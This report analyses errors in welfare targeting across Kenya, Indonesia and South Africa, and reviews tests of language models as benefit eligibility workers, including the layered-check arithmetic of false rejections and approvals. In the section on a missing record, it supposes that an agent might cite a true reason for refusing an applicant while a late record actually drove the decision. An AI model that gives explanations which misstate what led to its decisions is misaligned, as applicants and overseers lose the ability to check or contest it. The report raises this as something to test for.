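The last column divides each premium by 2.75 percent to give the income it implies. The authority's defence doesn't answer the criticism, because its shares describe what the model predicted and the dispute is about whether those predictions are right. A volunteer who registers families in a poor part of Nairobi told the journalists that most of them get a bill for 650 shillings, which implies an income of about 23,600. For clients below the poverty line, 650 shillings can be a tenth or more of what they have. The authority would still count such a household among the 92 percent with a modest premium.

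The authority promised to keep refining the tool as it collects more data. Only a new consumption survey could show whether the changes helped, because the registration forms don't record spending.

### Indonesia's deciles

Indonesia's national registry, known as DTSEN, ranks all families from poorest to richest and divides them into ten equal groups, or deciles, with decile 1 the poorest. Aid programmes use the deciles to help decide whom they serve. The statistics agency, BPS, built the registry's first version by merging three older databases and matching them with the civil register.

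The ranking is based on estimated spending. In Metro TV's *BPS Ungkap Penyebab DTSEN Tidak Gunakan Pendapatan dan Perubahan Desil* (2026), BPS official Nashrul Wajdi explained that income would be the ideal measure, but the agency has no income data for the whole population. BPS doesn't observe each family's spending either, so it estimates spending with a PMT that has more than 30 variables.

In August 2026 families with little money began to complain that the registry put them in decile 9 or 10, the richest fifth of the country. By then deciles affected much more than cash aid. *Mempersoalkan Akurasi Data untuk Akses Subsidi* (Jumar, 2026) describes their growing use for energy subsidies, and families also lost access to university scholarships because of their decile. The best-known complainant was Timbul, a pedicab driver in Kulon Progo, near Yogyakarta, whom the registry placed in decile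 9.

BPS moved him to decile 3. The agency said his data had needed updating but had not been invalid (Wibowo, 2026, *Soal Tukang Becak Masuk Desil 9 di Kulon Progo*). Old data probably explain most of his case, since his decile changed when his record did, but they are unlikely to explain every case. If a formula explained half of the variation in spending, and spending followed a bell curve, about 3 in every 100 families who belong in decile 3 would land in decile 9 or 10 even if every record were perfect. In a country with tens of millions of families, that would be more than 100,000 cases like his.

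A simplified rebuild of the formula by the Mandiri Institute, a research group, supports this view. The institute fitted it to 343,000 households in a national spending survey from March 2025, as one of its analysts described in The Jakarta Post. The rebuilt formula explained a little over half of the differences in welfare and put only about one household in four in the correct decile, compared with one in ten by chance.

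Many of those misplaced households are probably only a decile or two from the correct one, because neighbouring deciles between 3 and 7 differ by only 10 to 14 percent on the institute's welfare score. In one simulation, adding a motorcycle and an air conditioner to a family's record moved it from decile 2 to decile 5, where it would no longer qualify for some subsidies.

A family's rank can also change even if its circumstances stay the same. Each decile always holds a tenth of all families, so if BPS updates the records of one district and moves 1,000 families down into decile 4, it has to move 1,000 others out. The Mandiri analyst therefore wants BPS to update the whole country at once and programmes to keep paying families who cross a threshold until someone has verified the change.

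BPS also faced a more serious accusation, that it set the deciles to make poverty look lower. CNN Indonesia's *BPS Bersuara soal Tuduhan Manipulasi Desil Demi Turunkan Kemiskinan* (2026) reports that the agency denied this. Moving a pedicab driver to decile 9 can harm him, but it doesn't reduce the number of people in the poorest deciles, because the deciles have a fixed size and somebody else takes his place.

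### Five figures for Indonesia's errors

In September 2026 officials gave several error rates that measure different things but are easily confused. *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that BPS acknowledged a 23 percent error rate in its model of household spending. Republika's *Kemensos Ungkap 45 Persen Bansos Terindikasi tak Tepat Sasaran* (2026) reports that the social affairs ministry said 45 percent of social protection appeared to miss its target. In November, *40 Persen Data Bansos Tak Akurat, Warga Kini Bisa Sanggah* (Putra, 2026) gave a figure of about 40 percent. The table adds two figures from the Mandiri Institute.

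| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | BPS | Error in the model's estimates of household spending |
| About 40% | National Economic Council, 2024 | Aid data that the council judged inaccurate |
| 45% | National Economic Council | Social protection that seems to reach the wrong people |
| About one in three | Mandiri Institute | Poorest households that received no social assistance in 2025 |
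| About three in four | Mandiri Institute | Households that its rebuilt formula put in the wrong decile |

The ministry's 45 percent and the 23 percent from BPS do not show that the new registry halved the errors. The 45 percent concerns where the aid went and is closest to an inclusion error. It appears to describe the older lists, because the ministry gave it as one of the reasons for improving the data through the registry. The 40 percent also dates from before the registry, but it counts faulty data rather than wrong decisions. A record with a wrong address may still lead to the right decision, and an entirely accurate record may lead to the wrong one.

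The 23 percent could be the share of families placed in the wrong decile, which would be far below the Mandiri Institute's estimate of about three quarters. It could also mean that a typical estimate of spending is 23 percent too high or too low, which would fit the institute's results better. An error of that size would move a family in the middle of the distribution by about two deciles.

Of the five figures, the share of the poorest households that receive no assistance is the closest to an exclusion error for the current programmes. It includes families that the formula ranked wrongly, families that never registered and families that the programmes had no money to help. None of the five figures measures only the errors that the ranking causes.

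BPS plans to measure them. TVRINews (2026) reports that it will use the 2026 economic census to calculate more accurate deciles and compare these with the list of people who received aid. This check will be more useful if the census measures spending, because BPS will then have something like a reference survey. If the census records mainly housing and possessions, BPS will be comparing one formula with another, and both may miss the same families. BPS also intends to improve its ranking model with variables from this census, which would make the comparison less independent.

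### Registering and objecting

The government is meanwhile moving its aid programmes to a digital system called Perlinsos Digital. All current recipients have to register again, and anyone else can apply. Software identifies people by face recognition, which replaces an earlier method based on names and addresses. It then matches their details with records from several agencies to determine who is eligible. Almost two million volunteers help with registration. By late November 2026, nearly 28 million families were in the system, and the minister wanted 48 million by the end of the year.

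The decile remains one of the main inputs. Muhammad Qodari, head of the government's communication agency, said in RRI's *Digital Social Protection System Updated to Improve Aid Accuracy* (2026) that it is not the only one and that each programme keeps its own requirements. A change of decile therefore doesn't automatically end all of a family's benefits, though it can end important ones. Republika reported that 178,000 people in the Semarang and Demak area lost subsidised health insurance after their deciles changed.

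Face recognition can stop an official from confusing two people with the same name, but it doesn't measure whether either of them is poor. BPS also wants to add satellite images and scored photographs of houses to the PMT. Photographs would make it harder for households to lie about their roofs, but wouldn't show the sudden losses of income that a PMT already misses.

People who disagree with a result can object through two systems run by the social affairs ministry or one run by BPS. They can propose someone who deserves aid or challenge a recipient who no longer qualifies, and officials then check both against government records. Allowing challenges partly answers Khaoya's point about Kenya, because neighbours may report a mistake that the person benefiting from it would not.

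This procedure can help a family whose record is wrong, but not one whose record is correct and whose spending the formula still overestimates. According to Infobanknews, BPS says that new data don't automatically change a family's decile. To correct an overestimate, someone would have to visit the family and have the authority to overrule the score.

Villages and social offices submit and verify data, but only BPS sets the deciles, as an ombudsman explained in Ombudsman RI's *Ombudsman Ungkap Miskonsepsi DTSEN di Bateng* (2026). Many residents believe that the village decides, so they complain to officials who can change their data but cannot set their decile. In Yogyakarta, the ombudsman's office met BPS about poor people whose high decile kept them from receiving aid, according to Ombudsman RI's *Ombudsman DIY Temui BPS, Bahas Akurasi Data dan Penentuan Desil* (2026).

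Qodari cited the pedicab driver as proof that the correction procedure works. It did work for him, but his case had become national news. To show whether it works for other people, the government would need to publish how many objected, how long they waited and how many won. Harian Jogja's *Komisi X Soroti Data Desil, BPS Diminta Tuntaskan 2 Minggu* (2026) reports that a parliamentary commission asked BPS to update the decile data within two weeks because mismatches were holding up aid.

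Arief Anshory Yusuf, a member of the National Economic Council, had called in May for a panel of experts to develop the simplest and most accurate formula, openly and with peer review. That would let outsiders test the actual model, which nobody could do in Kenya.

### South Africa's database checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is for adults under 60 with little or no income. The government introduced it in 2020 as emergency aid during the Covid-19 pandemic, at 350 rand a month, and later raised it to 370. At the time of the court case, the income limit was 624 rand a month. People apply online, and the social security agency checks their details against other organisations' databases when they apply and each month afterwards. The process does not use predicted incomes or rank applicants.

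An applicant has to pass every check to be accepted. The table shows how somebody who is poor could fail each one.

| Database | Reason for rejection | How a poor person could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Population register | The identity details don't match | A name is spelled differently in two records |
| Tax and government payroll records | The person seems to have a job | An employer has not reported that the job ended |
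| Unemployment insurance and student aid | The person seems to receive other support | The support has stopped but the record remains |
| Bank accounts | More than 624 rand came in that month | A sister sent 700 rand for their mother's medicine |

The error in the last row, unlike the others, comes from the eligibility rule, which treats money arriving in an account as income. A better database would correct an outdated payroll record, but the bank's information about the 700 rand is already correct, so even the most accurate software would reject this applicant.

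Research on the grant found that over half of its target population lacked access to it. A limited budget and people who never apply may account for part of this high exclusion error. To attribute the error to the checks, researchers would need to follow applicants through the process and establish independently which rejected applicants were poor.

Rejected applicants could appeal to a tribunal, but the rules did not let them submit new evidence, and the tribunal checked the databases again. If an old payroll record wrongly showed that a woman was employed, she could therefore lose her appeal because of the same record and could not submit a letter from her former employer.

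The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in court. The government defended them as a way to direct limited money to people without other support. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in favour of the challengers. Among other things, it found that the government could not accept applications only online, and it rejected the broad definition of income and the limits on evidence in appeals.

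The government then sought leave to appeal. Under South African law, this normally suspends a ruling until the courts have dealt with the application, so the judgment did not immediately change what the software checked or what applicants could submit.

### What the three cases share

In all three countries, the household has to discover the error and prove it. Governments save money on interviews by using records and formulas, but this shifts some of the work to applicants, who must find the right office, understand a decision that may come without reasons, and obtain documents. The poorest applicants are often the least able to do this. The number of corrections therefore understates the number of errors, because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

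Both official replies also lack a comparison between the system's decisions and an independent measure of how people live. Such a comparison is the only way to find poor families who never complained. Kenya's authority instead published the distribution of its premiums, and Indonesia's government pointed to a driver whose record it had corrected.

Kenya and Indonesia use weighted formulas, and South Africa compares database entries with fixed limits. None of the three cases tests language-model agents, so they can't show whether an agent would make fewer or different mistakes. An agent could, for example, read a note explaining that the 700 rand was for medicine, which a fixed limit can't account for. But the applicant would need a way to submit the note, and the rules would have to allow the agent to accept it.

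## Tests of language models as eligibility workers

By late 2026, agencies mostly used language models for tasks related to eligibility decisions, and few had gone beyond planning or piloting their use for the decisions themselves.

### What agencies used in 2026

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that some US states were introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Researchers at Rutgers University had found in October 2025 that state websites for SNAP food aid rarely offered a chatbot, and that only Montana's included an eligibility screener.

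Other tools are for staff. In Los Angeles, the company Nava tested a chatbot with caseworkers for 14 weeks. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) describes a project to help SNAP staff interpret federal rules. According to IDinsight's *Benefits AI*, the consultancy that reviewed Kenya's premium formula is preparing an app that village workers in India will use to scan a family's documents and check its eligibility for 12 schemes.

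Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in SNAP cases. Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. Democratic lawmakers questioned the plan in August, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI to review* (2026). The "AI" in these reports could be a language model or an ordinary statistical model.

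| Task | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answering applicants' questions | Medicaid chatbots in some US states | Entering use |
| Helping staff interpret rules | Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles | Finished pilot, with a randomised trial |
| Helping staff interpret rules | Code for America and Anthropic's SNAP tools | In development |
| Reading documents and checking eligibility | App for village workers in India | First pilot |
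| Flagging doubtful cases | Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia | States have invested |
| Proposing decisions | Florida's SNAP eligibility check | Planned |

### Applying rules that fix the answer

Eligibility work includes two tasks that need different tests. One is applying legal rules, such as an income limit of $2,082 a month for one person, and researchers can mark a model's answers as right or wrong. The other is judging who needs help most when there are more eligible people than places. Reasonable people can disagree about that, so researchers can only compare a model's priorities with someone else's.

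The company Vals AI tests current models with *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of 459 questions about SNAP rules from all 50 states, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. A second model plays the applicant and gives further details only when asked. A third grades the answer against about seven criteria that SNAP policy experts have approved. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 77 percent of the criteria. The test covers advice to applicants, so the model wouldn't necessarily decide 23 percent of cases wrongly.

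In June, Vals AI also tested what helped the models most. The table shows the average share of criteria they met.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers at once | 28% | 33% |
| Model can ask questions first | 53% | 58% |

Asking questions helped about five times as much as searching the web. Even with both, models averaged only 55 percent on questions about income and household membership, which are central to most eligibility decisions.

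The true scores may be a few points higher. Vals AI checked the grading model against experts on 124 criteria and found that the model had wrongly failed 15 and wrongly passed 7. Some answers also depend on rules that states don't publish. One model, asked when unused benefits expire in Missouri, explained the two options that federal law allows but did not guess which one the state used, because the state's policy memos were behind a password. It met three of the five criteria, though a model working inside the agency could have read the memos.

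Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71 percent, below Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 57 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67 percent. An agency that replaces its model therefore needs to test the new one on the agency's own rules.

Finding the right rule can also be difficult. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) reports on search tools that match words in a question with words in benefit rules. The tools seemed reliable when questions used agency language but failed on applicants' plain language, which shares far fewer words with the official text. An agent that relied on such a tool could apply a rule correctly and still be wrong because another rule covered the case.

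*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could decide eligibility for 82 benefits in New York City. The researchers turned each benefit's written rules into a program that gives the correct answer. A model questioned a simulated household of up to six people and decided which benefits the household qualified for. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had an F1 score of 35.7 out of 100. F1 is high only when exclusion error and inclusion error are both low. If the two errors were equal, a score of 35.7 would mean each was about 64 percent. One of the researchers did the same job on 39 decisions and got 90 percent right. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the kinds of mistakes it made are still worth checking for.

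Models can also advise a person who makes the decision. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, built a set of 770 benefits questions and used it in a randomised trial with caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent correctly. Others saw suggestions from chatbots whose accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 percent on average, to about 69 percent if the gain is relative, and helped most with the hardest cases. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that the chatbot especially helped newer staff. But caseworkers tended to use it less as the 14-week pilot went on.

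### Checking official reasons against the law

California's version of SNAP, CalFresh, must send people a notice explaining why it approved, refused or ended their aid. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built software that checks whether the reason in a notice fits the law. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translated each regulation into a logical statement, for example that a household is not eligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. It then translated the notice into the same vocabulary. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, compared the notice with the regulations and the facts of the case.

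In one case, San Diego County had stopped a single person's food aid because their income was too high. The person had $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the stated reason, the solver found a contradiction and traced it to the income regulation.

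Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did the same with 50 cases from appeal hearings, testing each with its original outcome and the reverse. The software classified 97.7 percent correctly. It was less reliable at identifying the regulation involved, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

This is a promising check, but the test was easy. A notice that grants aid because income is too high contradicts itself, while a faulty notice in practice is more likely to count the wrong number of people or leave out a deduction. The test also used notices that had to be reconstructed from hearing records. A language model translated the regulations, so a mistranslated rule would affect every case that depends on it.

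Errors in the tests can also distort scores. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests in which models apply written rules. The scoring program for one tax test deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Rescoring the same answers without this error raised the share accepted by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. Another test gave full marks to replies that stated the right total cost but were wrong about whether the budget covered it. The audit did not cover the two SNAP and New York tests above, which may have flaws of their own.

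### Choosing among people who qualify

St. Louis, like many North American cities, has too little supported housing for its homeless population and aims to serve the most vulnerable households first. Staff ask each household a set of questions and score the answers with a points system called the VI-SPDAT. Caseworkers are supposed to use the score but can depart from it. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, August 2025) tested how language models would set these priorities.

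One study used ten pairs of household profiles that 458 online participants had judged in an earlier study. In each pair, one household would get transitional housing, which offers long-term support, and the other would get a place in an emergency shelter. Eight models made each choice ten times: GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, two Gemini 2.0 models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek R1.

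Given only facts such as income, disability and family size, the models chose the household more likely to become homeless again in some pairs and the less likely one in others. The human participants' choices had been similarly mixed. However, each model mostly made the same choice when given the same pair again.

When given only predictions of who would become homeless again, seven of the eight models consistently gave the better housing to the household at lower risk, while GPT-3.5 consistently gave it to the one at higher risk. Those seven therefore did the opposite of the city's policy of serving the most vulnerable first, which their instructions had not mentioned. When given both the facts and the predictions, most models moved towards the principle they had followed with the predictions alone.

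The second experiment used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep these confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. Each model compared two households at a time and picked the one that should get the more intensive help. For the single adults, this took about 21,000 comparisons, or 40 percent of all possible pairs.

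A method called Rank Centrality then turned the results into a full list. It works as if a marker kept moving from each household to one that beat it. The households where the marker would spend the most time rank highest. Each model produced two lists for each group, and the table shows how closely the lists agreed.

| Rank correlation | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
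| Llama's two lists with each other | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's two lists with each other | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama's lists with the VI-SPDAT | −0.18 and −0.19 | −0.07 and −0.20 | −0.15 and −0.16 |
| DeepSeek's lists with the VI-SPDAT | 0.12 and 0.07 | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

If a city had housed people from these lists, who got housing would have depended heavily on which run it used. Agreement with another official score, based on medical frailty, was no better, ranging from −0.03 to 0.16.

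The researchers also looked for the answers that most influenced each ranking. These changed from one run to the next and often included unanswered questions.

Pokharel and colleagues then checked which rankings best predicted who received intensive housing support. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked a randomly chosen recipient above a randomly chosen non-recipient 69 percent of the time. Llama did so about 62 percent of the time and DeepSeek 51 to 52 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. For families and young people, the models and the official scores all ranged from 51 to 57 percent. No ranking could have predicted these decisions very well, since they also depended on what housing was available that week.

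Oddly, Llama's rankings of single adults were slightly negatively correlated with the VI-SPDAT's, even though both predicted caseworkers' decisions better than chance. Only 68 single adults in the data got intensive support, so small differences between these figures mean little.

Critics consider the VI-SPDAT biased and too simple, so a model whose results differ from that score isn't necessarily wrong. A model that gives different answers about the same households is harder to defend. But the evidence of such instability comes only from the two small models, while the larger ones mostly repeated their choices in the paired test. The study includes no model released after early 2025, so it doesn't show how current models would do. An agency could test a stronger open model by running it several times on the agency's own questionnaires. Even if the resulting lists matched, the agency would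 still have to check that they followed its policy.

*AllotNet* (Nowak 2026) describes a small statistical model that ranks humanitarian cases in a queue for people to review and never rejects a case. It has so far been trained only on simulated data. A family at the end of the queue would still get no aid when the money runs out.

### A missing record and an irregular income

An agent can fail in ways that a fixed formula can't, because it can continue when a rule is incomplete. Suppose a programme admits a family of three if its income averaged no more than $1,000 a month over the last three months. Elena, a house cleaner with two children, earned $1,300 in August and $500 in October, after two clients moved away, but her September record is missing.

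A formula would either stop or insert the same preset value for every applicant. An agent could instead assume something about September, and the result would depend on what it assumed.

| Assumed September income | Three-month average | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as August, $1,300 | $1,033 | Refuse |
| Halfway between the two, $900 | $900 | Approve |
| Same as October, $500 | $767 | Approve |
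| Nothing | $600 | Approve |

The rule authorises none of these assumptions. Toles and colleagues documented this failure on real benefit rules, though with simulated applicants. Models often signalled that they were ready to decide before they had all the facts, and some asked for a child's age without checking whether the household had children. People who write software also make such assumptions. Xiao and Cai found that the answer key of one tax test put zero in place of a missing form.

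The agent could also refuse Elena because she hasn't proved that she qualifies. If the rules give her time to find the record and her true average is below the limit, this is a false denial. Benefit offices already refuse people for missing a step. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes how nearly half of SNAP denials in Missouri were for reasons such as a missed interview, at a time when applicants often couldn't get through to the call centre. Nationally, one in three applicants is turned down for procedural reasons rather than ineligibility, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. It is an inference that agents would do the same. The closest direct evidence is from St. Louis, where unanswered questions influenced the models' rankings.

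If the September record then arrives and shows $1,250, Elena's average is $1,017, which is too high to qualify. But another clause requires the office to use the current month's income when someone has lost work, and she qualifies with $500. If the manual doesn't specify which clause takes priority, a caseworker can ask a supervisor, and the office can then treat everyone the same way. An agent might apply one clause to Elena and the other to a neighbour with identical facts.

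Elena and her neighbour might get different answers because they describe the same job loss in different words. This too is an inference, but *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) gives some reason to expect it. The paper found that language models give different facts depending on how the user talks, and its test questions include eligibility for 50 US government benefits.

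Finally, the agent might refuse Elena and write that her average income exceeds the limit. That is true, and the CalFresh software would probably accept it. But the agent may have approved other families with the same average, and it might have refused her because her record arrived late. A language model generates its explanation as more text, which is not guaranteed to match what led to the decision. That this would happen in benefits work is also an inference. An agency could test it by giving the agent the same file with the record on time. If the decision changed, her average income was not the only reason for the refusal.

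Fixed algorithms can be opaque too, but outsiders can sometimes work them out. According to Axios, for more than a year and a half nobody on Arkansas's staff could explain an algorithm that had cut home care for disabled people. Kevin De Liban, who sued the state over the algorithm, eventually worked out the calculation himself. An agent that judges the whole file has no equivalent set of weights for a lawyer to recover.

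### What an agent can add

The same ability to go beyond a form could help Elena, because an agent could ask what she earned in September and why her income fell. Asking questions produced a large gain in the SNAP test, which suggests that this ability matters a great deal.

Agents can also keep track of more rules than a person can. India has over 4,650 welfare schemes, and many families don't know which ones they qualify for. Agents don't get tired either, whereas villagers seemed to in the Indonesian ranking meetings. Human caseworkers often make mistakes, and those in Los Angeles got half of the difficult questions wrong.

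Cost is another advantage. One of the cheaper models in the SNAP test met 68 percent of the criteria at about 3 cents a question, and the best one cost about $4. A typical proxy means test interview costs $13, though that includes sending someone to look at the house. In Missouri, an agent that answered routine calls could free staff for interviews. It could not simply take over the interviews, because Daw and colleagues note that call-centre staff who handle eligibility must be civil servants hired on merit.

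A language model can gather the facts without making the decision. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for mental health organisations in which GPT-4 picks out details such as age, income and savings from a description of the person. Hand-written formulas based on official rules then work out which benefits the person probably qualifies for.

Toles and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the rules as code before the conversation began. The code starts with an empty record and stops whenever it needs a fact that isn't there. The agent asks the applicant for that fact, adds the answer and runs the code again. In Elena's case, the code could not calculate an average without a figure for September, so the agent would have to ask for it. The method raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 35.7 to 55.6 with nearly the same number of questions.

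Such a design makes decisions repeatable, but it depends on the code being right. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports that GPT-4o converted policy into code more successfully when the logic was simple and the instructions were detailed. Checking the code on a few cases isn't enough, because errors can cancel out. Xiao and Cai found a tax program that counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out her own exemption, but still produced the correct total of $4,000. For a taxpayer with no dependants, the same logic would leave out $2,000.

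## The arithmetic of several checks in a row

In that tax program, two mistakes cancelled out inside one piece of code. Mistakes in successive layers can also cancel out, or they can compound, depending largely on how the agency connects the layers.

### All must approve, or one is enough

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones.

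Suppose 10,000 households apply for a grant and 2,000 of them are eligible. Each check wrongly rejects 15 percent of eligible households and wrongly approves 20 percent of ineligible ones. Assume for now that the checks make independent mistakes, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

If two checks must both approve, an eligible household has to get past each of them, and an ineligible household gets the grant only if both are wrong:

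false rejection = 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 = 27.8%

false approval = 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

If either approval is enough, the pattern reverses:

false rejection = 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.3%

false approval = 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 36%

With a majority of three, the result is wrong when exactly two checks are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

false rejection = 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%

false approval = 3 × 0.20² × 0.80 + 0.20³ = 10.4%

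| Rule | Eligible households rejected | Ineligible households approved | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 300 | 1,600 | 48% |
| Both of two | 555 | 320 | 18% |
| Either of two | 45 | 2,880 | 60% |
| Two of three | 122 | 832 | 31% |

Inclusion error is again a share of those approved, not of all ineligible households.

A majority of three improves on a single check in both respects, which neither arrangement of two checks can do. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If each of *n* members approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of

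(number of ways to choose *j* from *n*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

The best *k* depends on how many bad cases there are and how serious each kind of mistake is. In the example, requiring all three approvals instead of two would stop another 768 wrong approvals but cause 650 more wrong rejections. That is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is at least 85 percent as bad as a wrong rejection. Anyone who weights wrong rejections several times more heavily, as Cornia and Stewart proposed, should prefer two out of three. Requiring only one approval would be better still only if a wrong rejection were about 27 times as bad as a wrong approval.

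Agencies often run checks in a row because it saves money. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2025) shows that two medical tests have the same combined error rates whether a clinic runs them side by side or in sequence, but that a sequence takes fewer tests. Here, the second check covers only the 3,300 households that the first approved, so the agency runs 13,300 checks instead of 20,000. A majority of three takes more checks, about 23,000 even if the agency runs the third only when the first two disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, by Christensen and Knudsen, that mixed arrangements can reach combinations of errors that neither extreme can, but have to consult more decision makers.

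### When checks make the same mistakes

Two checks that use the same records, or two agents built on the same model, will often be wrong about the same households. Error correlation, written *r*, measures how much their mistakes overlap. If each check has error rate *e*, the chance that both are wrong about the same household is:

*e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

The second term is a covariance, and the same correction appears in veterinary work on pairs of tests for infected sheep, such as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*. With *r* = 0.4, both checks wrongly reject 7.35 percent of eligible households, compared with 2.25 percent if they were independent. When both must approve, the overlap has to come off the total so that it doesn't count twice:

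false rejection = 15% + 15% − 7.35% = 22.7%

false approval = 4% + 0.4 × 16% = 10.4%

If either approval is enough, false rejection is 7.4 percent and false approval is 29.6 percent.

An easier way to get the same numbers is to imagine that the second check copies the first in 40 percent of cases and decides independently in the other 60 percent. When it copies, it approves every household the first check approved, so it neither excludes more eligible households nor catches ineligible ones that the first check missed. Shared mistakes therefore mean that adding a second check excludes fewer additional eligible households, but they also remove much of its benefit in catching ineligible ones.

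| Effect of adding a second check that must also approve | Independent | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals stopped | 1,280 | 768 |
| Wrong rejections added | 255 | 153 |

Both effects shrink by 40 percent, so the second check still stops about five wrong approvals for each wrong rejection it adds. An agency that considers a wrong rejection more than five times as bad as a wrong approval is better off without the check, whatever the correlation. For an agency that wants the check, the correlation determines how much benefit it gets relative to the check's cost.

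This balance holds only if the checks' errors are equally correlated for eligible and ineligible households. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend Sah and Stiglitz's model to cases where the correlations differ. Suppose that ineligible applicants mostly get through with forged payslips that fool both checks, while eligible applicants are rejected because of unrelated mistakes, such as a misread date. The correlation might then be 0.8 among ineligible households and 0.1 among eligible ones. The second check would stop 256 wrong approvals and add 230 wrong rejections, close to one for one. Li and Hai also show that in such cases unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of eligibility than a split vote, because forgery is one of the few things that make every check agree.

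Published error rates do not show this problem. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the second check wrongly approves 20 percent of all ineligible households but 52 percent of those that the first check let through, which are the only ineligible households it will receive. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which analyses chains of AI checks that must all accept an answer, therefore argues for testing a checker on the mistakes that the earlier system makes. For a benefit agency, this means testing a fraud check on ineligible households that its scoring step approved. A test on a random sample of applicants would make the fraud check look much better than it is.

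Longer chains make the effect stronger. The next table assumes that, in 40 percent of cases, all the later layers copy the first.

| Layers in a row | False rejection, independent | False approval, independent | False rejection, shared mistakes | False approval, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 4% | 22.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 8.5% |
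| 5 | 55.6% | 0.03% | 39.4% | 8.0% |

When the layers share mistakes, false approval can't fall below 8 percent, because every layer wrongly approves some of the same ineligible households. Going from two layers to five lowers false approval by 2.4 percentage points and turns away another 17 percent of eligible households. The exact figures depend on how the layers' mistakes overlap, since the correlation between pairs of layers doesn't determine how often three or more make the same mistake. But false approval will have a floor whenever every layer wrongly approves the same group of ineligible households.

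Copying also makes majority votes less accurate. In the same model, a majority vote of three has a false rejection rate of 9.6 percent, compared with 6.1 percent if the votes are independent, and a false approval rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 10.4. Sales material for AI systems tends to quote the lower figures, which assume independence. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Lyzr, calculates on this assumption that five agents with an error rate of 5 percent each have a majority error of 0.11 percent. If the agents copied one another in 40 percent of cases, the error would be about 2.1 percent.

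Overlap of this size is common even in physical tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes results from patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. If the two results had been independent, treating a positive on either test as a warning would have caused false alarms for 19 percent of the people without cancer and found 99 percent of the cancers. It actually caused false alarms for 14 percent and found nine of the ten cancers, because both tests missed the same one. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but among the 1,299 people without cancer the correlation between the two results was 0.48.

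### Averaging scores

Layers can also produce scores, which an agency averages before it applies a cut-off. If two scores have the same error variance and their errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is:

(1 + *r*)/2 × the variance of one score

Averaging two scores with independent errors halves the variance of the error and cuts the typical error by 29 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls by 30 percent and the typical error by 16 percent. If the two scores always have the same error, averaging does not reduce it.

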